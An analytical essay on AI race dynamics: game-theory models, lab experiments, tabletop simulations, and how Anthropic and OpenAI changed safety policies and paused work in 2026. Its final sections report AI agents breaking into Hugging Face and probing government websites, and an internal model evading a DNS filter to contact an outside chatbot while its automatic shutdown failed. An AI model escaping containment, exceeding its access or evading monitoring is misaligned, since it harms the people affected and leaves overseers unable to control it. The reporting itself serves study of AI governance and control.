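A firm might race even for something with a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

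Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same logic exact for two players, treated as states, that are both close to deploying AGI. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other keeps a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

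Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, the chance of safety is 70%, each player loses 400 in a catastrophe and the follower gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is then 70 − 120 − 10 = −60, while the follower's is −120. A player who is sure that somebody will deploy therefore deploys first.

The cost of the catastrophe, D, lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't contain D. If D is 800 instead of 400, the leader expects to lose 180 and the follower 240, and the gap between them is still 60. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The range of V in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as D grows. In the example, it runs from about 14 to 186 when D is 400,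 and from about 14 to 357 when D is 800.

This is why Tan expects warning events to fail. A lesser disaster might convince both players that a full catastrophe would be far worse than they had thought, but that would only raise D and leave the winner's prize unchanged. A warning could also convince them that their systems are less likely to be safe, which would raise the threshold, but not by enough here. If their estimate of safety fell from 70% to 35%, the threshold would double to about 29, still far below 100.

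Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player doesn't deploy, the rival will, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait too, nobody deploys and the payoff is zero, whereas a player who deploys faces an expected loss of 60. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate because the model describes a race already under way. That may fairly describe the final weeks of a race, but it excludes the possibility that a frightening event changes what both sides do. The model also doesn't cover a warning that leads to new law. Tan's own remedies, liability and sharing the prize, work by changing the payoffs.

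Another weak point is Tan's assumption that the follower's share would be close to zero because the first AGI would dominate every field. With the numbers above, a follower who kept 45% would prefer to wait, since the threshold would rise to about 143. RAND, a research organisation, describes an open dispute over how long a lead would last. One view is that rivals will invest and imitate, so an early lead in AGI will erode as leads in earlier technologies did. The other is that an AGI leader could entrench itself permanently. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons to expect some lasting advantage: user data that improves the next model, AI systems that speed up their developer's own research, and the cost to customers of switching. None of these implies that the follower's share would be close to zero.

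Another of Tan's results depends less on who gets the prize. If a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels and instead adds to the incentive to deploy. The added incentive, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is D multiplied by the difference in safety. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 70% and its rival's at 60%, and the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 400, the premium is 40. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. In this model, the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan cites public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning. If this reasoning is what motivates them, removing the profit from AI would not slow them down.

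### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab breaks a promise to be careful even when it is certain its rival will keep the same promise. If AI development has this structure, agreements need penalties to enforce them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that AI development usually lacks this structure because a catastrophe also destroys the winner.

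In the essay's model, a player whose rival has paused gains by building only if the probability of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks the probability would have to be well above 50% before building stopped being worthwhile. In the model, that is true only for someone who thinks the end of humanity is no worse than winning is good.

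Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. In the same way, each lab prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so to pause, each lab needs assurance that the other will too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, find a similar switch when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

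The switch also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the game at the start of this section, if each fast lab adds 40 percentage points of risk and the split is 80/20, being careful is best whatever the rival does. Now suppose one fast lab creates a 40% risk and a second adds nothing. A lone fast lab expects 48, less than the 50 it gets when both labs are careful. But against a fast rival, a careful lab expects 12 and a fast one 30. This version is a stag hunt, in which each lab does best by matching its rival. A lab that believes its rival has already created the risk can go fast without adding to it, and Tan's players keep racing for the same reason.

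The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out when each kind of game arises if firms can watch and respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays level with that knowledge, and once it pulls ahead, the danger never falls as the gap grows. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard:

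- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain an agreement to stay level with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the paper's example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace. Yet a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. The middle zone between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

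In theory, this largely settles the dispute. Low danger produces something like a prisoner's dilemma, and higher danger produces a coordination problem. But even when the danger is higher, pacing depends on certain conditions. If safety knowledge has already fallen far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much. Secrecy also makes it easier to cheat, since a firm that can hide a new model for a while before releasing it can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle zone, pacing survives only if that delay is short. Audits that reveal internal models would help by shortening it.

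Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster arrives, with probability one. At moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. More transparency can make things worse for a while, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news instead of stopping first.

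Some replies to the stag-hunt argument accept that a catastrophe would be terrible for the winner. Polborn proves that however small the prize is relative to the catastrophe, players will drop all restrictions if a technological edge is decisive enough. The proof is sound, but the edge may have to be very decisive. Suppose there are two players, a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as winning is good, and loosening restrictions by 1% lowers the chance of survival by a relative 0.05%. For loosening to be worthwhile, a system that is 10% stronger would have to win about seven times as often as its rival, which is close to winner-takes-all. Polborn also shows that one stable outcome is always for every player to drop all restrictions, because a player gains no safety by holding back when its rival has dropped them all.

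*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a drawback of racing that simple payoff tables leave out. Racing gives safety researchers less time at each level of capability. It also makes risk evaluations less useful, because a developer that can't stop without falling behind has little use for a warning that it should. Anyone who calculates the payoff from racing using today's estimate of risk will therefore overstate the payoff.

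Hassabis and Amodei have both said they want to stop if everyone else does. In a January 2026 exchange that opens Fudenberg and Koh's paper, Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Their wish fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would want to carry on alone while everyone else paused. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have every reason to express the same wish.

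### Do customers reward safety?

In all these models, caution puts a lab at a disadvantage in the market. In most industries caution also helps a company, because customers avoid products that fail. A company that buys an AI agent doesn't want one that deletes its files, and a lab with a reputation for such accidents will lose business.

The invented game can include this. Suppose a lone fast lab's product fails visibly half the time, and when it does, enough customers leave to cut the lab's share from 80 to 30. Its average share is then 55, the split at which both labs choose to be careful, so competition produces safety without a regulator. If the product fails visibly only once in a hundred times, the average share is 79.5 and both labs go fast.

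Customers can punish labs only for faults they notice. They can't react to a catastrophe before it happens, and afterwards there may be no market left. Labs therefore have good reason to fix the faults that customers notice and much less reason to look for a rare, hidden one. Fixing visible faults could also reduce hidden ones if they share a cause, for example if an agent that ignores small instructions is also more likely to resist shutdown. But it could hide the problem if training removes the visible symptom and leaves the cause.

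The length of the race also affects how safely players act. In the model by Han and colleagues, an unsafe player who is found out loses that round's earnings, much as a company loses sales after a scandal. In one example, a round is worth 4 and the final prize 10,000. Over 100 rounds, a player caught every time would lose at most 400, so players act mainly to win the prize. Over a million rounds, the ordinary earnings are worth far more than the prize, and frequent detection keeps most players acting safely. The risk of losing customers is therefore a much stronger restraint on a lab that expects to sell software for decades than on one that expects to win everything within two years.

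*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) questions whether markets protect people from even ordinary harms. Its example is recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content widely despite healthy competition. But society bears part of that harm, and many users like the product, so the example doesn't show that customers tolerate failures that cost them money.

Competition can also make firms cautious. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins market share but shows the rival whether the technology is safe. If the two systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from its mistakes. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is low, the firms release too early. As that chance rises, they first wait longer than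 would maximise their joint profit, then hold back just as a coordinated industry would.

The model by Choi and colleagues is the best theoretical case that rivalry can restrain AI developers, but it assumes that a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, after which the system does no further harm. That assumption suits a faulty chatbot, but it rules out the worst scenarios, in which a system has escaped its developer's control and nobody can withdraw it.

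## What people do in experiments and simulated races

The economic models assume that each lab works out which choice benefits it most and then makes it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Researchers have paid volunteers to play simple races, and other teams have asked officials and experts to act out an AI crisis in tabletop exercises. The stakes are tiny, but the researchers can see every choice and change one rule at a time, which they can't do with a real company such as OpenAI.

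### A race between two players

In the most direct test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), pairs of people played two companies in a technological race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African.

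In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. If both choose safe, they earn 1 unit each, and if both choose unsafe, they earn 2 each. If only one chooses unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

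A winner who chose the unsafe option in any round may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose that option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Tied players face the same risk, and losers face none.

The table shows what players would expect to earn, in units, if they made the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

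| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At 10% risk, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so it is unsurprising that people raced. At 60% and 90%, this simplified game is a stag hunt, in which safe development is the better choice only if the rival is also safe. At 90%, two players who are always unsafe expect 6.8 units each instead of 59, yet participants chose unsafe more than half the time.

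This may be partly because the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead, even by half a step. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is always safe. A player who is unsafe just once finishes ahead with only a 10% risk of a setback, and so expects about 99 units instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The rate at 10% is significantly higher than at 60% or 90% in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other factors. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at 60%.

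The best predictor of a participant's next choice was what the rival had just done. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because the effect is less than half as large in the preregistered analysis and just misses statistical significance there (p = 0.057). That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may be due to some pairs choosing unsafe more often overall.

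The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. If a player who is level would choose unsafe 50% of the time, a player one step ahead would do so about 43% of the time and a player one step behind about 57%. This effect is barely significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other. It also reverses after a player's own unsafe move, when players who are ahead choose unsafe slightly more often. In a regression that ignores these differences, players who were ahead were, if anything, less safe, perhaps only because reckless players tend to get ahead. Overall, the experiment gives more support to the idea that people copy a rival than to the idea that they panic when they fall behind.

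Participants' taste for risk had no detectable effect on whether they chose unsafe. The experiment measured it before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This was the second registered prediction to fail, and Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings come from analyses they had not planned. Another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on those findings.

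The experiment also had no participants working without a rival, so it can't show how often people would have chosen unsafe development alone. That comparison would best test whether competition makes people take more risk. Unsafe development paid more in every round, even before any prize, so participants may have made some of the unsafe choices simply to earn more. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the shared danger of a real AI race.

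### Avoiding a shared disaster

Economists who study climate change have run experiments in which a disaster hits everyone. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

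When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average. Disaster was then certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Attitudes to risk had no discernible effect, as in the 2026 race.

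Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. Suppose nine students have bought 15 chips each and the group needs exactly 150. If the tenth student buys 14 to save €1, he loses €15. But if the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to all ten students together, so the group gains from a purchase that no member has a selfish reason to make. A €1 chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips.

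Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five versions of the game with ten groups in each.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
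| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down at about the calculated point. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, so the two papers are not independent confirmations of each other. The last column shows that students kept their promises when breaking one would have hurt them too, but mostly broke them when it would not, which matters for voluntary commitments by AI developers.

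Other group experiments mostly show that people cooperate less when they don't know the threshold where danger begins, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Their results differ on whether knowing the odds helps. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cite evidence that groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

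In their own experiment, they tested whether a warning partway through can help a group avoid a loss. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund, and everyone lost 90% of their remaining money if the fund ended up below a target. The fund reached $120 in 90% of the groups that knew this was the target, and in 30% of the groups that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240.

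Other groups started with the same wide range and received a warning before the sixth round. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 had little effect, with 40% of those groups reaching $120. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the share to 70%. With only ten groups in each condition, 70% is not significantly different from 30%, but contributions in the second half of the game were significantly higher than without a warning. Still, only two of the ten groups raised the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them safe.

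This weakens the hope that a frightening incident will make AI developers cooperate. An incident can show that a disaster would be terrible without showing how close it is. The students in Magdeburg cooperated without knowing the exact size of the loss, but they needed to know where the danger began. The equivalent for AI would be the level of capability at which people lose control, and nobody knows what that level is. The experiment probably overstates how readily AI developers would cooperate, because a student who kept money back saved only a few euros, while a developer who doesn't cooperate could win a market.

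Hurlstone and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which groups knew the threshold. In one, non-binding pledges greatly improved a group's chances of reaching it, because richer players used them to show poorer ones that they would pay more. In the other, a target that groups had to reach by the middle of the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one.

### Simulated races and crises

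Students playing for small sums may behave differently from executives who answer to a board. Simulation games give players realistic roles so that their choices are closer to real decisions. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game with cards and dice that a group of academics has run and refined since 2019. Players act as government leaders of the United States and China and as executives of companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

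A 2024 paper by the game's developers reported that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The firms in the game stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. An experiment with two buttons could not have shown this, because it doesn't include a government. If real companies do the same, a regulator who relies on their public statements will overestimate their caution.

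However, "generally" describes a pattern, not a measured rate. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025), who published the study in *Futures*, present the game as a way for participants to explore possible futures, which is different from measuring how often companies race. Avin helped create the game. Its designers decide how much a company gains by moving first, so players who race may be responding sensibly to the rules. Players may also race because they have read that AI companies do.

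The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on *AI 2027*, its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of that year. The forecast has two endings, and which one happens depends largely on choices by groups such as the US and Chinese governments. According to *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account, players can explore other outcomes, but the exercise keeps the forecast's speed of development. Organisers have also run a version in which an unusually worried and competent US government leads an international agreement to pause. That version partly assumes cooperation, so it can help players find weaknesses in an agreement but can't show how likely an agreement is.

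The largest recent series of exercises, RAND's "Day After AGI", concerns what a government does once a crisis has begun. Players act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported in October 2025 that it had run 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) drew on four sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. The Viral Uplift scenario involved the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create, so it concerned misuse more than loss of control.

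Senior officials represent a real government better than students do, and their discussions can expose missing plans or unclear legal powers. But these exercises begin with an acute crisis, so they can't show whether the officials would have acted before it. An official who recommends shutting down data centres in a two-hour exercise also doesn't have to deal with companies, courts or voters afterwards.

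## What the developers have done under pressure

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it withdrew that promise. Six months later OpenAI, which is usually less openly cautious, paused some of its training, days after Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's withdrawal supports the claim that competition weakens control over AI, while OpenAI's pause counts against it. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these companies have billions of dollars at stake. But we can't know what they would have done in 2026 without competitors, so the evidence consists of what each company gave up and the reasons it offered.

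### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, it would pause development and release. By the company's account, it would do so whether or not its rivals paused too.

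Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits itself to the industry-wide measures. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements by itself.

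The evidence of risk was most ambiguous in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available, a problem that fast development creates whatever the motive for it.

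Competition explains only part of this. A company without rivals would also struggle to interpret its tests, and it couldn't on its own keep out the best state hackers. RAND calls the security standard for that "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes the competitive argument more plainly. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

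Anthropic concedes in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected the situation to arise, before any less careful rival had forced the choice. This is still strong evidence that incentives affect safety rules, because Anthropic wrote in its own policy that it weakened one because of rivals. Competition is a more flattering explanation than lost revenue, and a company that cared about both would probably mention only competition.

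Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
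| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed to match or exceed the rivals' safety |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, which is what people usually mean by a race. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The second row commits Anthropic to behave like a player in a stag hunt, who is careful as long as the others are. But the commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' models, which they may be keeping secret. Secrecy therefore favours racing here, much as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

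Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, and it may base that decision on the pace of progress it expects as well as on what it has observed. The public versions of its risk reports omit some material, for reasons such as intellectual property and public safety. If Anthropic has classed a model as highly capable and the report on it is significantly redacted, the policy requires the company to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. Anthropic chooses the reviewer with the approval of the trust that helps oversee the company, and the reviewer publishes an opinion.

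Earlier changes to the policy are harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against, saying the dangers in question didn't warrant that protection. Anthropic could have made these changes to cut corners or to correct badly designed rules. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report.

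### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

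The conditions are stricter than simply allowing a developer to copy the worst company in the market. Their weak point is the test of overall risk, because each developer applies it only to its own contribution. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack from 1% to 10%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another half a percentage point. OpenAI could reasonably judge that increase too small to be meaningful. If four other companies each added the same amount for the same reason, the five would together add 2.5 percentage points.

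According to The Decoder, the same update followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could OpenAI's move to automated tests, which can do in hours what took people weeks. The shorter reviews were therefore not necessarily weaker. To tell whether they were, an outsider would need to know what the testers had stopped checking and whether the remaining tests caught the same faults.

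### What waiting costs

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public and have investors to satisfy. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) describes OpenAI's shareholders as disappointed with its growth. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

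Anthropic was growing faster, but success also creates pressure. By the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to the same report, or about $5.4 billion a month. Releasing a model late would put only part of that revenue at risk, because existing models would stay on sale, but some customers would move to a competitor that released a better model first.

These figures show that both companies have a motive to hurry, but not that either skipped a test because of it. A monopolist losing as much money as OpenAI would have the same motive. Competition probably explains part of OpenAI's spending, though, because a developer that buys less computing power than its rivals expects to fall behind. If so, competition can put pressure on a company long after the spending decisions it affected most directly.

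### Lobbying against rules that bind everyone

Developers' lobbying helps test the argument that no company can be careful alone. A developer that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it opposes such a rule, it either has another reason to hurry or thinks the rule is bad.

In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois, where an auditor checks once a year whether a developer is following its own guidelines and making the disclosures the law requires. Donnie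 Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a post by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat audit bills in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, agreed that the lack of such a policy was "the big issue".

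That answer hardly addresses the charge, since a company can report its incidents and still oppose audits. OpenAI's actions elsewhere are a better reply. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September the company endorsed a measure that would require independent reviews of AI models. Fowler had complained about inconsistency rather than audits themselves, and someone who objects to 50 different state rules can consistently support one common rule.

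His other objection, that the reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks, is weaker because the state would have no power to hold a model back. Still, reviews every four months would take up engineers' time, and a damning public report might make a release embarrassing. Anthropic had less to lose because its own policy already requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, so its support is only modest evidence of restraint.

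The lobbying has not visibly decided whether the bill will pass. The House passed its version, which had no AI provisions, more than two weeks before the Senate added them. Negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July, and the bill will fail unless both chambers agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Twelve bills are in that position, so the delay may have nothing to do with AI.

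### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused in August, even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue and Anthropic had just argued in a 186-page report that it didn't need to slow down. A simple theory of racing wouldn't predict this.

OpenAI slowed its model development for two reasons, both set out in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Right after the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced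 these measures on 18 August.

No law required the pause, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI therefore kept an expensive voluntary commitment while its main rival saw no need to slow down, which is evidence against the view that such promises are worthless. At the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the commitment.

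The cost of the pause is hard to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave only one figure, an estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause, so it didn't lose the roughly $1 billion in revenue that it averaged every two weeks in the second quarter. Altman said he still expected a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, less than a month after the Critical warning.

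OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to stop. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Some sceptics quoted in the Yicai report suspected that "safety" might become a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly, and an outsider couldn't easily tell the difference. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, while Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

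The second pause followed a failure of the controls. On 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses. It used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

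OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. It also decided to train a replacement for the model involved from scratch, giving up work it had already paid for. No regulator ordered these steps either, so they were legally voluntary. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that other agents had misbehaved on government websites, and that lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. Carrying on would have looked bad.

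On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a finished product, its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company wasn't satisfied with how it balanced this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence helps sell an agent, so this delay went against a commercial interest more directly than a pause in research did. It also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

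On 18 November, OpenAI made some of these emergency measures standing rules. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and a run stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast halt wouldn't have been enough in September, when nobody stopped the run for hours after a person saw the alarm. The automatic stop addresses that failure, if it works. The monitoring also has limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

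Anthropic also spent money on control. According to Fortune (2026), it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, and it blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell. Both companies have also released some models to selected partners first, which delays some of their income.

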